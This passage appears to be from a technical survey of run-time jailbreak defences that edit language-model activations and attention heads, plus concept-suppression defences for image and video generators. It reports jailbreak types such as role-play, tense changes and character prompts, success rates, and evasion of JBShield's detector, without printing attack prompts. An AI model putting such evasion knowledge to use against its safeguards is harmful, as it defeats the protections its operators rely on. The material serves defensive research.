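JBShield, the method by Zhang and colleagues that detects jailbreaks from two directions in activation space, also has a part that changes the activations. It acts only if the score for harmful content, $s_t$, and the score for jailbreak form, $s_j$, both reach their thresholds, $T_t$ and $T_j$:

$$\text{if } s_t \ge T_t \text{ and } s_j \ge T_j: \qquad H^{l_t} \leftarrow H^{l_t} + \delta_t v_t, \qquad H^{l_j} \leftarrow H^{l_j} - \delta_j v_j$$

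Here $H^{l}$ contains the activations of the tokens at layer $l$, $v_t$ is the harmful-content direction and $v_j$ is the jailbreak direction. Adding $v_t$ strengthens the model's internal danger signal, and subtracting $v_j$ weakens whatever the jailbreak introduced. JBShield applies each update at the layer where it measures the corresponding score.

The calibration prompts determine the size of each step. With $e$ for a prompt's last-token activation at the relevant layer,

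$$\delta_t = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\langle e, v_t\rangle - \text{mean}_{\text{benign}}\langle e, v_t\rangle, \qquad \delta_j = \text{mean}_{\text{jailbreak}}\langle e, v_j\rangle - \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\langle e, v_j\rangle$$

In an invented example, jailbreak prompts average 7 along $v_j$ and openly harmful prompts average 1, so $\delta_j$ is 6. Subtracting it moves a typical jailbreak prompt to 1, the level of an openly harmful request that the model would refuse. Along $v_t$, harmful prompts average 6 and benign ones 2, so $\delta_t$ is 4. Adding it moves a jailbreak prompt from 5 to 9, so JBShield raises the prompt well above the average for openly harmful prompts rather than just restoring it to that level. A harmless prompt that the detector flags by mistake would move from 2 to 6, and the model would probably refuse it.

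Such mistakes can be common. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one, so the detector's harmful-content test should have found nothing. The detector still flagged between 3% and 9% of these prompts on three models, and about 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

JBShield requires no training, but it needs 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts for each type of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five models and nine attacks, with 50 prompts for each combination. For five of the attacks, they generated new prompts against the defended model. They report that the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%, although averaging their published rates gives 2.6%. Most of the remaining successes were on Mistral-7B, where the average success rate was about 10%. Derya and Sunar later found that the defence was much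 weaker against prompts optimised to evade its detector.

Each update alone produces much of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Subtracting only the jailbreak direction left an average ASR of 12%, and adding only the harmful-content direction left 13%. But one attack, which hides the request behind indirect clues, still had an ASR of 100% on Mistral-7B with either update alone. Using both reduced it to 0%.

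### Steering selected sparse features

JBShield pairs its calibration prompts at random, so its directions can also pick up differences in subject and style. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, reduce this problem by comparing the same words in two contexts. Their method, CC-Delta, runs a harmful request alone and then inside a jailbreak that contains it word for word. A sparse autoencoder converts each token's activation into feature strengths $z_t$. For request $i$, with $T$ tokens, the difference is

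$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{\text{alone}} \ -\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{\text{in jailbreak}}$$

Both averages cover only the tokens of the request, so the words of the jailbreak affect the comparison only through their influence on the request's activations.

CC-Delta first drops features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, because these probably reflect the jailbreak's format. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a feature tends to change in one direction. The autoencoders have between 65,000 and 131,000 features, so many would appear to change by chance, and CC-Delta corrects for this. It ranks the remaining features by the size of their median change divided by the standard deviation. A feature that changes in fewer than half the pairs has a median change of 0, so the highest-ranked features are those that change in roughly 50%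 to 95% of them.

During generation, CC-Delta adds the average change $\Delta_f$ to each selected feature and converts the result back into an activation. It also adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder simply adds up one direction $u_f$ per feature, the whole procedure reduces to

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\sum_{f \in S}\Delta_f\,u_f$$

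where $S$ is the set of selected features and $\alpha$ the strength. Suppose a "danger" feature averages 4 for a request alone and 1 inside a jailbreak, while a "fiction" feature averages 0 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, CC-Delta adds 3 to "danger" and subtracts 2 from "fiction". This resembles JBShield's pair of updates, but CC-Delta has no condition. It adds the same vector for harmless prompts as for jailbreaks, so it relies on choosing features whose change does little harm to ordinary answers.

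That choice distinguishes CC-Delta from earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who strengthened features that were active when the model refused unsafe prompts. According to Assogba and colleagues, this increased refusals but substantially reduced performance on MMLU and similar tests. They suggest that earlier methods selected too few features and relied too much on automatic descriptions of what each feature means. CC-Delta often needed tens or hundreds of features. However, the tests of CC-Delta did not include O'Brien and colleagues' method, so the difference in performance loss comes from separate experiments.

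Assogba and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders and trained no new model. They selected the features from 2,020 pairs covering five attacks, then tested four models against thirteen attacks, including eight they had not used for selection. Some of those eight rewrite the request completely.

The results are mainly curves of safety against usefulness, because an operator can adjust both $\alpha$ and the number of features. On all four models, CC-Delta offered a better trade-off than Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds an average difference between activations directly, without an autoencoder. On three of the models, however, latent adversarial training, which retrains the model while disturbing its activations, reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta.

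The improvement depends on more than the autoencoder. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trade-off worsened when the researchers either stopped matching the request's tokens or removed the statistical selection. Without either step, the defence was safe but the model was hardly usable.

### Rescaling the heads behind one jailbreak

A defender can also change how much particular attention heads contribute. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) did this for a jailbreak that changes only the grammatical tense of a harmful request. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference between the jailbroken answer and a refusal. They did the same for requests where the jailbreak had failed, then selected the heads that mattered only when it succeeded.

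Silencing the selected attention heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while silencing random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2. The selected heads therefore contribute to the jailbreak, but most of its effect remains without them.

Instead of silencing a head, ASGuard multiplies each entry of its output $H$ by a learned factor in a vector $s$. The product then passes through the layer's output matrix $W_O$:

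$$(H \odot s)\,W_O = H\,\big(\text{diag}(s)\,W_O\big)$$

Training adjusts only $s$, until the model refuses the jailbreak prompts. The right-hand side shows that an operator can then build the scaling into the weights. This fixed scaling acts on every request and is equivalent to a small permanent edit to the weights.

ASGuard also changes the model permanently. Park and colleagues fine-tune the model on examples of refusal with the scaling switched on, then remove the scaling. They reason that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads, and that it keeps this ability afterwards. Because the finished defence is in the weights, it is not strictly a feature-level defence. The table gives the ASR for the tense jailbreak, in per cent.

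| Model | No defence | Scaling only | Full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 | 37 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 26 | 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 17 | 9 |

On Llama, scaling alone achieves most of the reduction, while on Qwen the fine-tuning contributes twice as much as the scaling. The training and test requests appear to come from the same collection of 100 harmful requests, so some of the full method's success may come from training on the same or similar requests. Results on two attacks that the training did not cover are better evidence. On Llama, the full defence lowered the attack success rate from 15% to 1% for one and from 30% to 15% for the other, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

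After the fine-tuning, ten of Llama's eleven vulnerable heads no longer appeared among the components that explained the jailbreak. Some of them still carried information about tense, but the model had apparently stopped using it to decide whether to refuse.

### Learning which heads to scale, and by how much

ASGuard chooses the heads first and the strength afterwards. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, argue that the two choices depend on each other, since a head that is useless to silence may be useful to amplify. Their method learns both together. It multiplies the whole output $o$ of a selected head by one positive number:

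$$\hat{o} = \alpha\,o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{\top}w}{\sqrt{D}} + b\right)\right]$$

The vector $\tilde{q}$ is the query that the head computes for the current token, rescaled to a standard size, and $D$ is its number of entries. Each head has its own learned $w$ and $b$, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ controls the strength. For example, if $g$ is the hyperbolic tangent and $\lambda = 1$, an input of 1 to $g$ multiplies the head's output by 2.14, an input of −1 multiplies it by 0.47, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. The same head can therefore contribute more for some tokens than for others. A single factor changes only the length of the output, while ASGuard's separate factors can also change its direction.

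To choose $K$ heads, training gives each head $j$ a score $s_j$, adds random noise $\gamma_j$, and selects the $K$ highest totals. The noise makes it try different combinations. Selection is all-or-nothing, which is a problem for a method that learns by small adjustments, because a slight change in a score usually has no effect. Training therefore uses the strict selection to run the model, but calculates the adjustments as if each head had a partial membership of

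$$\tilde{m}_j = K\cdot\text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{s_j + \gamma_j}{\tau}\right)$$

where a lower $\tau$ concentrates the membership on the top heads. The procedure begins with all heads active, then learns the selection and the scaling together, and finally refines the scaling for the heads it has chosen. The language model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the undefended model's own answers.

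AttentionSwitch acts only while the model reads the prompt. The rescaled outputs change the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt's tokens, and the model uses these when it writes the answer.

Obidov and colleagues tested five models with 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attacks, six of which were not in the training data. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.58% of the attacks on average, compared with 71.2% for the undefended models. The following variants use the same scaling but select the heads differently.

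| Heads scaled | Attacks rejected (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, learned together with the scaling | 96.58 | 97.68 |
| 20%, chosen by ASGuard's procedure | 94.73 | 97.52 |
| All | 92.26 | 97.36 |

With the learned selection of heads, 3.4% of attacks succeed, compared with 5.3% for ASGuard's choice of heads and 7.7% for all heads. This improvement comes without any loss in answers to harmless requests. ASGuard itself rejected 79.5% of attacks on average in the same tests, so the figure of 94.73% is not its own result. ASGuard was designed to repair one known weakness, so it may not suit a broad set of attacks.

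In another comparison, Obidov and colleagues trained versions of AttentionSwitch that choose the heads before learning the scaling, versions that use a fixed scaling factor for each head, and versions with both restrictions. The results suggest that learning the heads and the scaling together is the smaller of AttentionSwitch's two advantages.

| Scaling | Heads learned together with scaling | Heads chosen first |
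|---|---|---|
| Depends on each token's query | 96.58 | 92.65 |
| Fixed for each head | 82.87 | 80.78 |

Letting the factor depend on the token adds 12 to 14 points to the rejection rate, while joint learning adds 2 to 4. The token-dependent factor changes with the input, so an operator cannot build it into the weights as they can with ASGuard's scaling. The gain from token dependence is therefore good evidence for changing activations at run time, at least on these models and attacks.

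AttentionSwitch's lead over other defences is narrower. DDPO, an earlier method with the same lead author, adds a trained vector to the input of one layer. It rejected 96.0% of the attacks on average but answered only 91.2% of the harmless requests.

### Limiting a layer's update without a target

JBShield and CC-Delta need directions, and AttentionSwitch needs examples of refusal. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks differ too much for a fixed target to suit them all. Their method tracks how the model's attention changes during generation and uses these changes to scale the update of one layer.

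The signal is attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ over $n$ tokens,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

If a head gives four tokens equal weight, the entropy is 1. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.12. TERM averages the entropy over all heads in the layer and over a window of tokens. It takes a baseline $H_{\text{base}}$ at the end of the prompt, measures $H_t$ again at each step of the answer, and subtracts a small margin $\delta$:

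$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

A positive value means that attention is more spread out than it was while the model read the prompt. TERM converts this into a scaling factor $\omega_t$ in three stages:

$$\eta_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(\kappa\left(\frac{\Delta H_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \tau\right)\right), \qquad C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \text{clip}\big(1 - \beta C_t,\ -1,\ 1\big)$$

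Here $v_t$ is a running average of $(\Delta H_t)^2$, $\tau$ a threshold, and $\kappa$ and $\beta$ set how sharply the method responds. The sum $C_t$ carries over part of its previous value, so a lasting change counts for more than a brief one. If $R_t$ is the update that the layer would normally add to its input, TERM replaces the layer's output for the most recent tokens with

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t R_t$$

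Suppose the input is 10 and the update is 4, so the normal output is 14. With $\omega_t = 0.5$ the output is 12. With 0 it is 10, as if the layer did nothing, and with −1 it is 6. TERM guarantees that the scaled update is never larger than the original one, but the output can change by more than that. Going from 14 to 6 is a change of 8, twice the size of the original update.

Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ removes most of the information about the size of $\Delta H_t$. The ratio approaches 1 whether $\Delta H_t$ stays at 0.01 or at 0.1, so TERM reacts mainly to whether attention stays above the margin, and much less to how far above it is.

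It also takes time to respond because $C_t$ starts at 0. With $\rho = 0.9$, $\beta = 2$ and $\eta_t$ close to 1, $\omega_t$ would be 0.8 at the first token and about −0.3 at the tenth, so a harmful answer could begin before the defence had much effect. AttentionSwitch acts before the first token appears.

The calculation does not identify harm or point towards a refusal. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers can also produce a lasting rise in entropy, and they treat $C_t$ as a control signal instead of a label. The evidence for TERM is therefore its test results. Without any training, it blocked an average of 97.00% of jailbreaks from seven attacks on one of its three main models and 98.43% on another. On all three, it blocked more attacks on average than seven other run-time defences and refused fewer harmless requests. Scaling the same layer by the same amounts at random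 times would show whether entropy is useful for timing the intervention, or whether weakening that layer is enough.

### A floor along the assistant direction

Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how a model's activations differ between playing a character and behaving normally. They had three models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and again with instructions to behave normally. They averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average for normal behaviour minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted.

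Activation capping stops the model from moving too far from its normal position on this axis. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the limit, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

If $\tau = 3$ and an activation measures 5 along the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it measures 1, the minimum is −2 and the rule adds $2v$, which raises it to 3. Although it is called a cap, the rule sets a floor on the component along the axis and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Capping and SafeCA's energy normalisation both keep a quantity within a range measured beforehand, but capping raises one component that is too low, while energy normalisation shrinks attention responses that are too large.

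Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which they report is close to the average for the model's normal answers. The cap therefore probably also adjusts many ordinary activations slightly.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with a character likely to comply. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without any training. Undefended models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of such prompts, so a reduction of that size would still leave roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also used these evaluations to choose the layers and the floor, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

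Moving a model towards the assistant end of the axis usually makes it give a harmless answer rather than refuse. The researchers found this in a related experiment, where they added a multiple of the axis to the activations instead of capping them. When the prompt asked a model to play an eco-extremist and explain how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. This is closer than a refusal to the aim of an image defence, which keeps the harmless part of a request.

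The axis measures distance from the normal assistant, not harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the normal assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A floor on the position along this axis could therefore make a model worse at harmless fiction, which the four benchmarks for general ability did not measure. Jailbreaks that do not rely on a character may also leave the position largely unchanged, and the main test did not include them.

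The floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If normal answers in a language lie below the English floor, the cap alters them even without a jailbreak. If they lie far above it, a jailbreak can move the model a long way before the cap takes effect.

### Comparing the results

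| Method | Models | Attacks | Main safety result | What is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 9 types | Average ASR fell from 61% to 2% | Nothing |
| CC-Delta | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 types | Better trade-off than CAA on all four models | Nothing beyond existing autoencoders |
| ASGuard | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B | Tense changes, plus 2 other types on Llama | ASR for tense changes fell from 42% to 8% on Llama | Scaling vectors, then the model's weights |
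| AttentionSwitch | DeepSeek 7B, OpenChat 3.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna-13B, Gemma 3 27B | 9 types | Average rejection rate rose from 71.2% to 96.58% | Choice of heads and their scaling |
| TERM | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 7 types | 97.00% and 98.43% blocked on two models | Nothing |
| Activation capping | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 1,100 prompts that assign a character | Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% | Nothing |

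These methods, like AEGIS and SHIFT, cannot be ranked from the published results, and the attacks used to test them differ widely in strength. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 87.5% of the attacks in Obidov and colleagues' tests, but the tense jailbreak in Park and colleagues' tests succeeded against it 42% of the time.

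## How much fidelity is lost for a given gain in safety?

A model's directions for harmful and harmless content are rarely at right angles, so removing one usually changes the other. Let $h$ be a direction for blood and $b$ a direction for the colour red, both of length 1. Their overlap is the dot product $h^{\top}b$. If a defence subtracts an amount $m$ along $h$ from an activation $v$, the component along $b$ becomes

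$$(v - m\,h)^{\top}b = v^{\top}b - m\,(h^{\top}b)$$

The harmless component therefore changes by the amount removed times the overlap.

Suppose the harmful direction $h = (1, 0)$ and the red direction $b = (0.4, 0.917)$ have an overlap of 0.4, and a bloody scene has the activation (5, 4). Its red component is 5.67. Projection removes the harmful component of 5, which lowers the red component by 5 × 0.4 = 2, to 3.67. Repulsion that pushes the harmful component from 5 to −5 reduces it by 10, which lowers the red component by 4, to 1.67.

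A harmless picture with the activation (0.5, 4) has a red component of 3.87. Projection removes only 0.5 along $h$, which lowers the red component by 0.2. A fixed push of 5 lowers it by 2, more than half its original value, while a gate that stays closed leaves it unchanged.

Two random directions in a 1,280-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.03, so an overlap of 0.4 is a sign that the concepts share something, as blood and ketchup do.

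### A theorem about steering strength

The overlap formula describes activations, but users see only the output, which a small change in an activation may not alter. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) work out how steering should affect a language model's answers. They add a fixed vector at several layers and call its size the strength, written $r$ here.

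Alignment is measured as $B$, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is measured as the probability of the correct answer to a question that has one, such as a multiple-choice question about law.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last activation with a vector for that token. Softmax converts these scores, called logits, to probabilities. Steering changes the last activation, and Wolf and colleagues assume that the length of this change, $\lambda r$, is proportional to the steering strength.

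For alignment, they also assume that the change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by a margin of at least $\Delta$ per unit of length. The logit gap between the two kinds of answer then grows by at least $\Delta\lambda r$, which multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$. In terms of $B$, with $B_0$ for its value before steering, this becomes

$$B(r) \ \ge\ \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}\,r + \text{arctanh}(B_0)\right)$$

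The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, so alignment rises almost linearly before levelling off. The printed theorem has $\Delta\lambda$, but its proof gives $\Delta\lambda/2$. With the proof's version, guaranteeing a given level of alignment takes twice the strength the paper states.

For helpfulness, the assumption is that questions unrelated to the steered behaviour have random overlaps with the change. Steering then raises the logits of some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others. If one wrong answer gains $x$ and an equally likely one loses $x$, their combined weight is proportional to

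$$e^{x} + e^{-x} \approx 2 + x^2$$

The linear parts cancel, and the wrong answers gain weight only through the square. The theorem generalises this to

$$P(r) \ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2\beta^2 r^2\right)}$$

$P_0$ is the probability of the correct answer before steering, $\sigma$ is the spread of the random overlaps, and $\epsilon$ is the probability of the rare tokens that the calculation leaves out. The factor $\beta$ reflects how the random shifts average out over the wrong answers. Steering makes some wrong answers more likely relative to the correct one and others less likely. $\alpha$ is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' total probability, so it is at most 0.5.

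This invented example shows both effects. The model initially has a 25% chance of giving an aligned answer to a harmful request, and $\Delta\lambda = 1$. On an unrelated question, the correct answer initially has a probability of 60%, and two wrong answers have 20% each. Each unit of strength raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5.

| Strength | Aligned answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
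|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 60 |
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 2 | 71 | 49 |
| 3 | 87 | 39 |
| 4 | 95 | 29 |

The first unit of strength gains 23 points of alignment for 3 points of helpfulness. The fourth gains 8 points and costs 10.

### Choosing a strength

As long as a defence of strength $r$ raises alignment by $g\,r$ and lowers helpfulness by $c\,r^2$, each extra unit of strength adds the same amount of safety but reduces helpfulness by more than the last. An operator who values a point of safety $w$ times as much as a point of helpfulness should set $r = wg/(2c)$.

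An operator who must keep usefulness above a fixed floor, as in Liang and colleagues' statement of the defender's problem, can instead use all of the permitted loss $L$. The strength is then $\sqrt{L/c}$, so doubling the permitted loss allows only 41% more strength, and at most 41% more safety. Halving $c$ by choosing a direction with less overlap has the same effect, with no further loss of helpfulness.

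Wolf and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 2 13B, using steering vectors from 128 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version, already trained to behave well, in the opposite direction. In every case, a strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of $B$ or shift it substantially. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects peaked near zero strength and fell roughly along a parabola, with a loss that was still moderate at 2.5. With very strong steering, accuracy approached 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. Scores on a programming test also peaked near zero strength.

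### Where the theorem may not apply

The theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, so it cannot show that weak steering preserves helpfulness, because the true value could lie far below the bound. It also doesn't prove that weak steering reduces helpfulness. Since $\alpha$ is at most 0.5, the bound drops below the original probability $P_0$ only when $\lambda\sigma\beta r$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. Wolf and colleagues fitted values of 0.33 to 0.66 for $\lambda\sigma\beta$, so the threshold is a steering strength $r$ of about 2.1 to 4.3. The claim that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly therefore depends on the experiments.

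The evidence for the margin assumption is also weak. The theorem requires every aligned answer to be ahead of every misaligned one, but the test compared only the averages of the two groups, on three harmful instructions per model. The test gave a $\Delta\lambda$ of about 0.1 to 0.4, while fitting the alignment curves gave 0.5 to 3. If the fits used the formula as printed, correcting for the missing factor of 2 raises the fitted values to between 1 and 6 and widens the gap. A second version of the theorem allows a few misaligned answers on the wrong side of the boundary, but it holds only up to a limited vector strength, so it doesn't guarantee that a strong enough vector defeats any attack.

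The straight lines in the harmfulness experiment are weaker support than they look. The model always output its most likely token, so its response to each instruction flips abruptly at some strength. The average over 100 instructions rises smoothly because they flip at different strengths.

Effective jailbreaks are harder to steer against because tanh is almost flat near −1, so much of the fidelity is lost before safety improves much. If the jailbreak in the example above leaves only a 1% chance of an aligned answer, a strength of 2 raises this to 7% and a strength of 4 to 36%. But at a strength of 4, the chance of a correct answer to the unrelated question has fallen from 60% to 29%.

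The most important limit concerns harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Random overlap is plausible for questions about medical genetics, but not for a request to kill a frozen computer process. A vector that favours refusal will consistently favour it for such requests too, so the linear effects no longer cancel and the loss of fidelity can grow as fast as the gain in safety. Tests that use only unrelated questions will not detect this loss.

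The theorem also covers a fixed vector that acts on every prompt. A gate changes the trade-off because it may apply the vector at near-zero strength to a harmless prompt and at full strength to a jailbreak. The theorem does not apply to image generators, which have no single correct token whose probability could fall, but experiments on them show a similar trade-off.

### Safe because the images are ruined

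Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS by replacing its selected attention heads with random ones. The attack success rates are for visual synonyms, and the other columns for ordinary captions.

| Concept | Heads | Attack success rate (%) | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Selected | 3 | 30.21 | 69.0 |
| Nudity | Random | 0 | 22.12 | 260.1 |
| Violence | Selected | 0 | 30.66 | 66.7 |
| Violence | Random | 0 | 19.02 | 548.7 |

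The undefended model has an FID of 68.6. The random intervention destroys the pictures, but it would still rank above AEGIS and all 16 rival defences on nudity if attack success rate were the only measure.

The gate may cause part of the damage. With random heads, it probably opens for many harmless captions, which then receive a much larger total change. Giving both groups of heads the same average change would show how much of the damage comes from the location itself.

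### Turning up the strength

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of heads they change, the strength $\alpha$ and the gate's threshold $\beta$. They plotted the results as a Pareto frontier, the set of settings where any further gain in safety reduces image quality. They chose the settings for their main tests from this frontier, changing 9% of the heads for nudity and 11% for violence. If they chose them using the test prompts, the published balance between safety and image quality is probably a little better than an operator would get on new prompts.

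Konovalova and colleagues report the same pattern for SHIFT on FLUX.1. Increasing the strength removes more nudity but lowers the CLIP score and raises FID. Comparing the gated version with one at a constant strength of 30 gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. The gated version removed 507 of 612 detections of exposed body parts and raised FID on ordinary captions by 0.28. The constant-strength version removed 20 more detections and raised FID by another 0.39.

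Each of those last 20 detections therefore came with an FID increase about 35 times the average for the earlier ones. The ratio is approximate, because such small changes in FID may be partly noise and the two versions differ in more than strength. But the direction agrees with the theorem and suggests that an operator should weigh the final few percentage points of safety against the fidelity lost.

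For this reason, Konovalova and colleagues cap the gate in SHIFT so that prompts closely related to the forbidden concept do not receive a push strong enough to spoil the image. They consider the gate optional when an operator suppresses only one concept.

SafeCA's results seem to contradict this pattern. When Liang and colleagues applied SafeCA to more denoising steps, the attack success rate fell while SSIM stayed about the same. But SSIM may be a poor measure here, because once a video's layout has changed, further changes to its content may barely affect the score. The stable SSIM is therefore weak evidence that the added safety didn't reduce fidelity.

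Safety and fidelity both improved as Liang and colleagues raised the number of harmless calibration prompts to about 64. The attack success rate fell and SSIM rose. With more examples, SafeCA can estimate the normal range of attention more accurately, so it should suppress fewer harmless tokens.

### Ordinary captions and hard negatives

The comparison of AEGIS with other defences for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. The attack success rate is again for visual synonyms.

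| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | CLIP, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions | CLIP, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 30.85 | 68.58 | 33.12 |
| AEGIS | 3 | 30.21 | 68.99 | 35.32 |
| ConceptPrune | 11 | 30.63 | 72.25 | 32.63 |
| CAD | 12 | 30.90 | 68.31 | 30.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17 | 28.80 | 77.37 | 31.14 |
| Receler | 20 | 30.13 | 70.10 | 31.36 |
| SafeGen | 24 | 30.74 | 67.59 | 33.97 |
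| UCE | 30 | 28.22 | 110.35 | 33.40 |
| SAeUron | 70 | 29.32 | 80.42 | 31.52 |

On ordinary captions, CAD does better than AEGIS, with a CLIP score 0.69 higher and an FID 0.68 lower. Both of CAD's scores are close to the undefended model's. CAD also blocks most other attacks, with attack success rates of 4% on I2P and 8% on MMA-Diffusion. An operator who cares mostly about ordinary captions could reasonably prefer CAD.

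The order reverses on hard negatives, such as the mannequin in beige shapewear. CAD's CLIP score falls 2.39 points below the undefended model's, while AEGIS's rises 2.20 points above it. CAD loses fidelity only on prompts near the boundary, as the overlap argument would lead us to expect of a defence that removes whole heads. AdvUnlearn loses about 2 points on both kinds of prompt, so its damage is more general.

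The hard-negative test uses only five prompts per concept, and some of its scores are difficult to believe. UCE, for example, scores slightly above the undefended model, even though it badly damages images generated from ordinary captions, as measured by FID. The test can raise a suspicion about CAD, but settling it would require a few hundred prompts and human ratings.

For violence, the results are closer on some measures. CAD and AEGIS have nearly the same CLIP score on ordinary captions (30.64 and 30.66), and AEGIS has the lower FID (66.70 against 68.67). On the hard negatives, which include the chef chopping tomatoes, the undefended model scores 33.26, AEGIS 34.77 and CAD 31.92. Two run-time defences, SLD-Strong and SAFREE, score lower than CAD, at 30.72 and 30.56, so acting at run time does not in itself preserve fidelity on harmless prompts.

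On FLUX.1-dev, AEGIS barely reduces fidelity on ordinary captions, perhaps partly because its defence is also weaker on this model. The nudity defence raises FID from 67.49 to 67.56 and lowers the attack success rate from 86% to 48% on Ring-A-Bell and from 85% to 40% on visual synonyms. A negative prompt, which lists what the generator should avoid, does worse on both fidelity and safety, raising FID to 85.53 and lowering the two rates only to 69% and 67%.

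### Rivals with the same training data

The comparison of costs is fairer for the three rivals that Huang and colleagues retrained on visual synonyms. These are the results for nudity.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80 → 0 | 30.58 → 29.56 | 69.41 → 70.45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17 → 0 | 28.80 → 29.59 | 77.37 → 70.24 |
| ConceptPrune | 11 → 7 | 30.63 → 29.85 | 72.25 → 82.87 |
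| AEGIS (not retrained) | 3 | 30.21 | 68.99 |

Retrained ESD lowers the CLIP score by 1.29 points relative to the undefended model, and AEGIS lowers it by 0.64. Retrained ESD blocks all the visual synonyms, so the remaining choice is between its slightly greater safety and AEGIS's slightly better images. The difference between the two defences is much smaller than it appeared from the original attack success rates of 80% and 3%.

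The retraining results for violence are less reliable. AdvUnlearn's violence figures after retraining (an attack success rate of 6.74%, a CLIP score of 29.85 and a FID of 82.87) are identical to ConceptPrune's nudity figures. A rate of 6.74% corresponds to 6 of the 89 nudity prompts but to no whole number of the 121 violence prompts, so the row was probably copied by mistake.

### Video: a better defence and a perfect score

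On video, the safest defence changed harmless output more than at least one other did. Liang and colleagues measured attack success rates on two benchmarks and how much each defence changed the videos generated from 100 harmless prompts.

| Defence | ASR, T2VSafetyBench (%) | ASR, SafeWatch (%) | $D_{\text{semantic}}$ (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29 | 28.33 | 0 | 1 |
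| Keyword filter | 45.36 | 19.33 | 0 | 1 |
| VideoEraser | 43.25 | 15.33 | 0.0377 | 0.1110 |
| SAFREE | 39.64 | 16.67 | 0.0379 | 0.1877 |
| T2VShield | 29.73 | 14.96 | 0.0222 | 0.3766 |
| SafeCA | 23.93 | 13.33 | 0.0316 | 0.3449 |

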